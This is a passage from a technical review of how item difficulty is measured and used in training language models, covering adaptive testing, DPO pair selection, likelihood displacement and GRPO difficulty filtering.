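The 50% target also applies only if test-takers can't guess correctly. Birnbaum's three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success for test-takers who don't know the answer. The most informative item is one that the test-taker gets right about 68% of the time if that chance is one in four, and about 81% of the time if it is one in two.

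### How an adaptive test runs

Lord (1969), in *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing*, described the aim as matching each item to the ability inferred from the examinee's earlier answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, apply a modern version to language models. They first estimate the properties of every item from the answers of a pool of more than 3,000 models. Testing a new model then proceeds as follows:

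1. Set the ability estimate to 0, the middle of the scale, and ask the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Mark the answer and update the estimate. With a = 1 and a standard normal prior, a correct answer to an item of difficulty 0 raises the estimate to about 0.4.
3. Compute the Fisher information of every unused item at the new estimate.
4. Pick one of the five most informative items at random and ask it.
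5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, after at least 30 items and at most 500.

The procedure needed between 30 and 89 items per benchmark, compared with thousands in the largest of the full benchmarks.

Choosing items by information alone could produce a mathematics test made up almost entirely of algebra, because the algebra items happened to discriminate best. *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests* therefore treats item selection as maximising information subject to constraints on, for example, content, format and word count. Before each item, the shadow-test method assembles a complete test that satisfies every constraint and includes the items already given. The test-taker then gets the most informative unused item in that test.

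The other problem is that the same few items would appear in test after test until examinees learned them in advance. In the journal version of that work, van der Linden and Veldkamp (2004) randomly make items ineligible and adjust the probabilities as testing goes on. The random choice among five items in step 4 serves a similar purpose.

Both precautions have counterparts in training. A trainer who always took the best-matched pairs could end up with pairs about a single topic, or repeat a few until the model memorised them.

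### Adaptive tests of language models

Adaptive testing suits a model in training because the model's ability changes so much. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then tested saved checkpoints from the initial training of six other models. In a simulated run on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the most informative items shifted from very easy at the start to very hard at the end. The items selected for a real 7-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

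With 100 items per benchmark, adaptive testing reduced the fluctuation in scores between successive checkpoints by about two thirds compared with measuring accuracy on random items. Most of this reduction came from the choice of items, since scoring random items with the same statistical model left almost as much fluctuation as before. Adaptive testing scores also predicted models' ranks on related benchmarks better, but the scoring method contributed more to that improvement than matching item difficulty to the model's ability.

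The method also selected fewer mislabelled items, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item test from MMLU, compared with 0.75 in a random sample. An item with the wrong answer key tends to discriminate poorly, because strong models are marked wrong on it as often as weak ones, and the factor a² then lowers its rank. This protection requires many models' answers to the same item.

Preference training often uses graded scores instead of right and wrong answers, and the theory can handle them. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) keep the logistic curve for the average score and make the variance proportional to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score. They again choose items with μ near one half.

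However, matching is only as good as the difficulty estimates. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) estimated the difficulty of 29,309 benchmark items from just 12 models. Depending on the ability level, between 21% and 88% of the items appeared to carry almost no information, but the share never exceeded 10% after allowing for uncertainty about their difficulty. Neither version reliably beat random selection at reproducing the full benchmark's ranking of the models. Mandujano Reyes thinks this is because the ranking was easy to reproduce, since it came from the same fitted model and almost any reasonable sample could recover it.

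All these methods select from existing questions, whereas generative evolving testing, introduced in *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), writes new ones to find where a model's values begin to fail. It replaces ability with "value conformity", a model's tendency to answer in line with human values on bias, ethics or toxicity. In each of ten rounds, a generator based on Llama 3 8B writes 100 prompts meant to match the current conformity estimate in difficulty. Eight models answer every prompt, and their answers show how difficult it actually was. The method then updates the estimate using the ten prompts closest to the target and trains the generator on those that miss by a wide margin.

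With about 150 items per model, the results agreed better with public safety leaderboards than those of a fixed test or earlier adaptive methods. Writing new items accounted for only part of this improvement. On a validity measure combining agreement with leaderboards, similar items and out-of-distribution items, the full method scored 0.88. A version restricted to existing items scored 0.86 and did slightly better than the full method on the out-of-distribution part.

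Jiang and colleagues also tested eight models with two automated attack methods. All the models scored close to zero, so the results did not distinguish between them. Prompts that defeat every model are poor for comparing models, although they might still be useful for training.

### Why an informative item may not teach

An item is informative if the model's answer narrows the estimate of what it can do now, and instructive if training on the item improves what the model does later. A question about an arbitrary fact, such as a street number, can be a well-matched test item, but learning the answer helps with no other question. If a test-taker always fails a certain kind of problem, the examiner learns little from another failure, but the test-taker might learn a lot from a worked solution. DPO provides something like a worked solution in the chosen answer, whereas a test normally gives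 no feedback.

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, analysed teaching directly and arrived at a different target. Their learner chooses between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. It perceives a signal of strength d plus random noise, and it errs when the noise outweighs the signal. If κ is the learner's precision (one divided by the standard deviation of the noise), the error rate is

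$$\text{error} = \Phi(-\kappa d)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Learning raises κ by gradient descent on the error rate. The speed of learning therefore depends on how fast errors fall as precision grows:

$$\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial \kappa}\right| = d\,\varphi(\kappa d)$$

where φ is the normal density. If the signal is very strong, φ(κd) is tiny because the learner hardly ever errs. If the signal is very faint, d is close to zero, and slightly better precision still leaves the learner guessing. The product is largest at κd = 1, where the learner is right 84.1% of the time, or about 85%.

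The optimal accuracy stays the same as the learner improves, so the trainer has to keep making the signal fainter. This gives the matching view its strongest theoretical support. Precision grows with the square root of training time when accuracy is held constant, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of time when difficulty is held constant.

Simulations agreed with the theory. Wilson and colleagues trained a two-layer network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, or as small or large, while holding its training accuracy at levels from 70% to 95%. Accuracy on the full test set was highest when training accuracy was about 85%, and the best and worst settings differed by around 10 percentage points.

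Part of the gap between the 85% and 50% targets comes from the question format rather than from the difference between measuring and teaching. In a choice between two options, 50% correct is pure guessing, and Wilson and colleagues' formula gives no learning at that point. In item response models without guessing, 50% is the midpoint between certain failure and certain success. Adding a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly moves the information peak in these models to 81%, close to the 85% target.

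The exact figure also assumes that the task has two options, the noise is normally distributed, the learner uses gradient descent on the error rate itself, and learning changes the size of the noise but not its shape. Wilson and colleagues obtained 82% with Laplace noise and 75% with Cauchy noise. Their formula also gives about 82% for logistic noise, which corresponds to the preference model behind DPO. Wilson and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two categories or with training in batches, where harder examples may help if learning is fast. They also note that a Bayesian learner with perfect memory would reach the same conclusions from a given set of examples in any order.

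Ranking two answers is a choice between two options, so the result is at least relevant to preference training. It suggests choosing pairs that the model ranks correctly a little more than 80% of the time. But a language model does not learn by adjusting a single noise level, and DPO minimises a different loss. The theory also concerns how fast a learner improves at the task it practises, and Wilson and colleagues did not test whether the gain carried over to other tasks or survived later training.

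### Where DPO and noisy labels depart from the rule

DPO does not favour well-matched pairs by itself. Suppose the scaled log-ratio gap βΔ plays the part of ability minus difficulty, with a = 1. The probability p that the model gives to the correct ranking then determines both the Fisher information and the DPO weight:

| Scaled gap βΔ | Probability given to the correct ranking, p | Fisher information, p(1 − p) | DPO weight, 1 − p |
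|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The weight and the information are nearly equal on easy pairs. On pairs the model ranks wrongly, the information falls while the weight keeps rising towards 1. At a gap of −3, the weight is about 21 times the information.

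The two quantities differ because they treat the label differently. Fisher information describes an answer that the examiner has not yet seen. If labels really followed the model's probabilities, the weight would be 1 − p with probability p, and p with probability 1 − p. The average squared weight would then be

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is exactly the Fisher information. In DPO, however, the label is already fixed, and the loss treats it as correct. A confident disagreement between the model and the label therefore produces a large weight whether the model or the label is wrong. A trainer who wants well-matched pairs has to select them, because the loss will not.

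Label errors make that selection risky. Rasch wrote his model in an equivalent form, which van der Linden gives as

$$p = \frac{\tau}{\tau + \xi}, \qquad \tau = e^{\theta}, \quad \xi = e^{b}$$

The Rasch model treats a test item as a contest between the test-taker's strength, τ, and the item's strength, ξ. The preference model behind DPO has the same form, but the contestants are two answers, and each answer's strength is e raised to its reward. Under this model, a labeller picks the worse answer about 5% of the time when the better answer's reward is higher by 3. The error rate rises to 12% at a difference of 2 and 27% at a difference of 1, and it approaches 50% as the rewards become equal.

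The pairs whose labels carry the most information about the difference in quality are also those most often mislabelled, which fits Lin and colleagues' summarisation results. An examiner expects some randomness in answers and combines many of them, but a preference trainer usually has only one label per pair. Taking the majority of three independent labels would lower the error rate at a quality difference of 1 only from 27% to 18%.

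A model may be undecided about a pair of answers because it has not yet learned to tell them apart, as when one gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the model cannot identify which. It may also be undecided because the answers are equally good, like two competent summaries of the same article. The first kind of pair is worth training on, but the label on the second is close to random. Matching by the model's uncertainty selects both kinds, so a trainer also needs some evidence of how much the answers actually differ in quality.

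### Changing abilities and uncalibrated answers

Adaptive testing assumes that ability stays the same during the test. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue for adaptive tests of AI in *Position*, explicitly limit this assumption to a short test in which the test-taker can learn nothing new. Van der Linden notes that even asking a person the same item twice can change their ability, through memory or learning. Training is meant to change the model, so answers from an earlier round measure the model's ability at that time, not its current ability.

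Trainers can work around this by testing each new checkpoint without updating its weights during the test. Hofmann and colleagues found that about 20 HellaSwag items were enough to estimate one model's ability with useful precision early in training, and a little over 80 were enough midway through. Trainers could run tests that short between rounds of preference training, though someone would first need to build a suitable bank of items.

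The basic models also summarize performance as one number. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from models with several abilities, and from a single ability across all six benchmarks, than from fitting each benchmark separately. For values, one number can be badly misleading. Among the eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested, Llama 2 7B had the highest conformity on bias and toxicity and the lowest on ethics. Training prompts matched to its average would have been too easy for bias and toxicity and too hard for ethics. Multidimensional adaptive tests can track several abilities, but a trainer would have to choose those abilities in advance, and a new failure might not fall under any of them.

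A more basic problem is that self-generated negatives have no known difficulty, because the model writes a new rejected answer each round. Test items have known difficulties because many test-takers have already answered them. One model's results on new items cannot separate its ability from their difficulty, because adding the same constant to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Even a large item bank has a similar problem with its hardest items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so they cannot guide the testing of a stronger model.

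When a program can check the answers, trainers don't need a difficulty scale, because the model's success rate estimates p directly. In open-ended conversation, they have to rely on a judge to estimate how close a new rejected answer is to the chosen one.

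## The case for leaving out the hardest pairs

Easy-to-hard schedules and ability matching both assume that every pair becomes useful at some point in training. Other researchers argue that some pairs never do, at least for a given model, and that trainers should remove them. Even a correctly labeled pair can do harm, they argue, if the model cannot detect the relevant difference between the two answers. Suppose the chosen answer is a sound proof and the rejected answer is a shorter proof with a subtle gap. A model that can follow neither might learn only to prefer longer proofs.

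### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues make the most direct case for leaving out the hardest pairs. They rank pairs by validation loss, which is the DPO loss of each pair under models that did not train on it, averaged over three random splits of the dataset. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest pairs, from easy to hard, and discards the rest.

Leaving out the hardest pairs only makes sense if difficulty is a property of the pair rather than an accident of one training run. Researchers tested this by recording when each of 300 held-out pairs was learned in 40 runs, with four models each trained on ten subsets. The order was much the same in every run, but it depended somewhat on the model, since a 7-billion-parameter model gained less from a ranking made by a 3-billion-parameter model than from its own.

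The main experiment used two datasets and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It compared training on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. In the easy-to-hard runs, performance rose and then declined when training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so most of the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

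On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO trained on half of UltraFeedback reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% on Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for standard DPO. On Llama 3 8B it reached 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut after seeing results on the same instructions, although a different judge scored those results.

### Wrong labels or limited capacity?

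The obvious objection is that the hardest pairs simply have wrong labels. Gao and colleagues tested this and two other explanations on Mistral 7B with the smaller Argilla dataset:

- **Wrong labels.** They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still fell when training reached them.
- **A shift in the kind of data.** They mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch, so that the model never stopped seeing easy ones. This did not help either.
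- **A poor learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither prevented the decline nor delayed it.

The label test is evidence against most of the hard pairs being mislabeled, but a large minority could still be. If 30% have wrong labels, reversing every label leaves 70% wrong. A more targeted test on UltraFeedback reversed only the labels that conflicted with a strong reward model's scores. This raised the length-controlled win rate of standard DPO by 0.3 points on Mistral and 0.9 on Llama, far less than excluding the hard pairs did.

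The researchers' examples suggest two kinds of hard pair. Around the point where performance starts to fall, the labels they inspected were correct but the tasks required skill, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the top of the difficulty ranking, some labels looked wrong. In one pair, the task was to punctuate a short travel headline. The rejected answer did this, while the chosen answer added a long, unrequested description of the Alaskan coast.

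One of the hardest pairs also contradicts the rest of the dataset. Its chosen answer was in much the same style as the rejected answers in the easiest pairs, which were gushing and childish, full of giggles and exclamation marks. A model that had learned the usual preference would confidently rank that pair "wrongly", and more capacity would not obviously resolve the contradiction. The researchers show only three pairs at each level, however, so we can't tell from the examples how common such contradictions are.

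The best evidence that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on Argilla pairs from easy to hard and fitted a curve to find where performance peaked. Performance peaked with the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. We would expect this pattern if larger models can learn from harder pairs, but also if they tolerate wrong labels better.

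### Hard prompts in self-play training

While Gao and colleagues used fixed datasets, Xiao and colleagues asked whether hard prompts cause similar problems when the model writes both answers itself. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for all three models on which Xiao and colleagues compared the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback prompts with easier ones.

| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
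|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The hard prompts improved all three models, but they helped the two weaker models less than easier prompts did. For the strongest model, they were almost as useful as easier prompts. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity, but capacity here cannot mean size, because the Tulu and Llama models have the same base model and number of parameters and differ in their earlier training. If training alone can make hard prompts more useful, a prompt that a trainer excludes in the first round may be worth including by the third.

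The researchers then tried to make better use of the hard prompts on Tulu. Training on the full set in random order gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.4%, and training from easy to hard gave 33.8%. They also tried to improve the chosen answers by picking the best of 20 samples instead of five, which gave 33.6% when applied to the hardest 20% of prompts and 33.2% when applied to the hardest 40%. Taking the chosen answers from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.4% for the hardest 20% and 26.1% for the hardest 40%.

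Xiao and colleagues conclude that poor chosen answers are not the cause. The test with 20 samples supports this better than the test with the larger model, because the larger model's answers also differ in style and length from what the smaller model would write.

Removing the hardest prompts helped. Tulu reached 36.9% without the hardest 30%, compared with 33.5% when the researchers removed 30% at random. Mistral reached 31.0% without the hardest half, compared with 29.3% for random removal. The benefit on Tulu held with two other reward models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding requests, the gains over the full set were only about half a point. The researchers had used AlpacaEval 2 to choose what share to remove, which favours their method on that benchmark.

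### How a chosen answer loses probability

Other research explains how DPO can push a model in the wrong direction even when a pair is correctly labelled, by making the chosen answer less probable. Several groups had noticed this drop in probability before *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it likelihood displacement and traced it to pairs whose answers the model represents similarly.

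The mechanism is easiest to see when each answer is a single word. Before choosing a word, a language model summarises the text so far as an internal vector, h. Each word z has its own output vector, w_z, and its score rises with the product w_z · h. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. To widen the gap between the chosen and rejected words, DPO moves h in the direction w_chosen − w_rejected. But every other word's score also depends on h, so

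$$\text{change in score of } z \;\propto\; w_z \cdot \left(w_{\text{chosen}} - w_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

In an invented example, each word's vector is a single number, its position on a scale of agreement. "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never", a more emphatic refusal, at −2. Each word's score also includes a constant, which sets the starting probabilities. Suppose the trainer prefers "No" to "Never". The direction of the update is −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. If h moves by 1, the score of "Yes" rises by 1, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2. The last column shows a step of the same size when the trainer instead prefers "No" to "Yes".

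| Word | Position | Before training | After preferring "No" to "Never" | After preferring "No" to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| No | −1 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Never | −2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

In the first case, "No" goes from 3.5 times as probable as "Never" to 9.5 times, so the loss falls as intended, but "Yes" becomes the most probable answer. This happens because whatever "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out of the update, leaving only their difference, which here happens to point towards "Yes". In the second case, "No" also loses probability, but to another refusal. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

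Similar answers tend to produce small updates, but the danger remains. After the first step, the log-ratio gap is only 1, which at β = 0.1 lowers the pair's weight from 0.50 to just 0.475, so training keeps moving the model in the same direction. A second step of the same size would raise the probability of "Yes" to 0.88. Real training also changes the output vectors, which can offset part of the effect.

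Razin and colleagues observed the effect in real models by training each on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

For longer answers, they measure similarity with a score called CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

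Here a is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer's tokens, and b is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is zero if the sums are identical and strongly negative if they have little in common. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores varying between sets. The chosen answers lost more probability as scores rose, and gained probability when scores were low. Neither the amount of shared wording nor the similarity of the answers' final internal vectors predicted the effect.

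### From refusal to compliance

Razin and colleagues found their most striking result in a setting close to iterative preference training. They sampled two answers per request from each of two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. A judge preferred refusals to compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals.

DPO on these pairs made the models less safe. Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell similarly. A trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain this, because the training was meant only to teach refusal.

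Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. Most of the low-scoring pairs contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. The filter in the Staged-Competence experiment, which kept only pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, would have removed much of the same risk before the curriculum began.

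This is a serious problem for a loop that trains a model on its own answers. As the model becomes safer, both answers in a pair will more often be refusals, so a larger share of the pairs could undo the training.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Later studies have found that similarity between the answers only partly explains why the chosen answers lose probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the drop to a few outlier tokens, and adding a penalty on such tokens kept the chosen answers' probability roughly steady under DPO. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) point to tokens that appear in both answers. Lowering their probability in the rejected answer can also lower it in the chosen one. Their alternative loss limits the decline that DPO causes late in training.

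The effect also appears in models that handle both images and text. In *ACPO* (2026), the chosen answer's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then fell steadily. The study's remedy is to treat the two answers differently, so that training acts mainly on the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) takes a theoretical approach and looks for ways of penalising drift from the reference model that stop DPO from driving both answers' probabilities towards zero.

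*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the difficult pairs but does not apply a preference loss to them. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. In tests on five model families, ComPO improved on existing approaches, including on length-controlled win rates.

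If a different loss can make the hardest pairs safe to use, the harm comes from combining those pairs with a particular loss, and leaving them out is only one remedy.

### Imitating the chosen answer

Pang and colleagues offer a simpler alternative to exclusion. They first trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs with successively smaller rating margins, and confirmed that DPO does worse on harder data. They then proposed MixDPO, which applies DPO to the pairs with larger margins, from easy to hard. For the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with margins below 0.5, about 12% of the total, it trains the model to imitate the chosen answer without using the rejected one, so nothing pushes the chosen answer's probability down.

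The results for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, were mixed:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO won clearly on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to standard DPO on Arena-Hard. In the same table, Selective DPO had a large lead over standard DPO in raw win rate, but the lead disappeared once the benchmark controlled for length. On Mistral 7B, its length-controlled win rate was 3.9%, compared with 5.1% for standard DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers, and length seems to account for most of its advantage here.

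MixDPO's gain was sensitive to which pairs the model imitated. Raising the margin threshold to 1.0 cut the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%. At 1.5, where the model imitated about half the data, the rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. When the researchers instead used DPO on the hardest tenth of the pairs and imitation on the next hardest, the rate was 8.7%. The claim that small-margin pairs still help therefore holds only for a narrow range of margins.

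Pang and colleagues note that the final imitation stage also limits answer length, so part of the gain may reflect style more than the difficulty of these pairs. A run that ended by imitating the same number of easy pairs would help separate the two effects.

The evidence that displacement can destroy refusals is strong, but it is unclear whether displacement also explains why hard pairs lower chat scores. Pang and colleagues tried several existing remedies for displacement on the same model and data, and all of them led to scores below standard DPO's 9.4%. Removing the tenth of pairs with the highest CHES scores gave 8.1%, and removing half gave 6.2%. Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that displacement is often benign in ordinary conversation.

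### The opposite result from a similar ranking

Qi and colleagues found that the hardest pairs can be the best to keep. They select the tenth of the data with the smallest log-ratio gaps, counting negative gaps as smallest. Validation loss rises as the gap shrinks, so if both methods use the same scoring model, their rule keeps exactly the pairs that Selective DPO would discard first.

They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT on four datasets and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

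| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The hard pairs matched or beat the full set, but a random tenth of the data scored within about 1.5 points of them each time. The model had scored 2.6% before training, so training on almost any small sample produced most of the improvement. These results are stronger evidence that much of the data is redundant than that hard pairs are especially valuable.

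The two studies also use different scoring models. Gao and colleagues score pairs with copies of the target model trained on the rest of the dataset, so a high loss can reveal pairs that contradict the other labels. Qi and colleagues use a separate Llama 3 model, and a pair that it ranks as difficult need not contradict the dataset. Comparing both rankings on one target model would show whether the difference in scoring models explains the disagreement.

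### Skills that leave with the hard pairs

Excluding hard pairs can also remove data the model needs. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Gao and colleagues' Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after standard DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO on half the data. Adding another 10% of the data raised the score to 28.6%. The researchers give two reasons: many of the discarded pairs involved mathematics, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational form that was not counted as correct. The larger Gemma 2 9B scored less than a point lower with Selective DPO than with standard DPO.

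A similar loss in safety could go unnoticed. Gao, Xiao, Pang and their colleagues judge their methods mainly on general helpfulness, and none of them tests the trained models with adversarial attacks, so their results provide little evidence about whether removing hard pairs makes a model easier or harder to manipulate. A developer who uses a chat benchmark to pick the cut-off could discard the pairs that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour without seeing any change in the score.

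Razin and colleagues measure refusals, and their results favour removing pairs of similar answers. But some of the most useful safety pairs may look just like the ones they removed. Two cautious replies to a question about medication might differ only in whether they reveal a lethal dose. A similarity filter could discard that pair along with a pair of interchangeable refusals, although only the medication pair contains a distinction the model needs to learn.

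## Whether harder problems, or their order, help in reinforcement learning

When training on hard preference pairs fails, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is the labels, the loss or the model's limits. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and logic problems removes some of this uncertainty, because a program checks each answer against a key and no judge has to compare answers. If harder problems or an easy-to-hard order help in general, the effect should be easiest to see in RLVR.

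### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training models in mathematics. For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, often eight or sixteen. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

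$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns from a problem only when some of its sampled answers are correct and others are wrong.

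For a problem with success rate p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), the same expression as the Fisher information of a simple test item. The chance that a group contains at least one correct and one wrong answer is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | almost 100% |
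| 25% | 0.19 | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 81% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 34% | 56% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% | 15% |

A problem that the model solves 95% of the time has the same figures in the table as one it solves 5% of the time. As the success rate moves away from 50%, the variance falls faster than the chance of a mixed group. At a success rate of 10%, the variance is about a third of its peak, but more than half of groups of eight are still mixed.

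Dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same overall weight, because the average squared advantage is always exactly 1. What changes is how GRPO shares that weight among the answers:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

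GRPO reinforces a single correct answer among eight much more strongly than any answer in a group split evenly between correct and incorrect ones. This is useful if the model found a sound argument, but GRPO reinforces a lucky guess just as strongly.

### Filtering problems by success rate

The most direct use of this arithmetic is to discard problems that the model solves too often or too rarely. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had the model attempt each problem 16 times during training and kept only problems with a success rate within a set range. They replaced the discarded problems, so the batch size stayed the same. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

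| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| All except those with no correct answers | 24.9% |
| All except those with only correct answers | 24.2% |
| All with mixed answers | 27.3% |
| Success rate between 20% and 80% | 29.8% |
| Success rate between 30% and 70% | 30.1% |
| Success rate between 40% and 60% | 29.9% |

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 30–70% filter raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

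The one-sided filters did worse than no filter. Bae and colleagues think this is because training needs a balance between reinforcing good answers and penalising bad ones. The result could also be due to chance, since groups with no correct answers carry no signal about correctness and removing them should do little harm. The 3-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, moved in steps of about 3.3 points, so a single step changes the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

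Filtering also takes computing time. The 40–60% filter beat plain GRPO's best result in fewer than half as many updates, but the model had to attempt many more problems to fill each batch.

This kind of filter creates a curriculum without anyone writing a schedule. The model in training had an average success rate near 50% on each batch. Bae and colleagues also tested fixed checkpoints from before and after training on the same batches, and both had lower success rates on the later ones.

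Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer intermediate problems. They measure how much there is to learn from a problem by the divergence between the starting model and the best model for that reward, given a penalty β for drift. For a reward of 0 or 1, the divergence and their proposed lower bound are

$$D = \log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta} \;\ge\; \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

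The formula for D is right, but the inequality does not always hold. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the divergence is 0.120, below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The right-hand side is an approximation for large β. As β decreases, the divergence peaks at lower success rates, at about 42% for β = 1 and 10% for β = 0.1. By this measure, the model often has more to learn from fairly hard problems, but it rarely samples the correct answers it would learn from. The case for intermediate difficulty therefore depends on the chance of a mixed group and on the experiments.

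Groups that are all correct or all wrong may also harm training indirectly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCuRL*, point out that when every advantage is zero, only the drift penalty still acts on the model, pulling it back towards the reference model. Their method switches off the penalty for such groups. It also adds harder problems once the model does well enough on the current ones, and keeps the easier problems to limit forgetting.

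### Conflicting results on hard problems

A filter can hold difficulty at a chosen level, but researchers disagree about which level is best. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li and colleagues) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. One version trained only on problems that the model currently solved in 3 to 5 of 8 attempts. A staged version moved through five bands of increasing difficulty, from problems solved in 5 to 7 of 8 attempts to problems solved in 1 to 3. The table shows average test accuracy over three random seeds.

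| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Medium band throughout (3–5 correct out of 8) | 64.5% |
| Staged, after the next band (2–4 correct) | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the last band (1–3 correct) | 64.1% |

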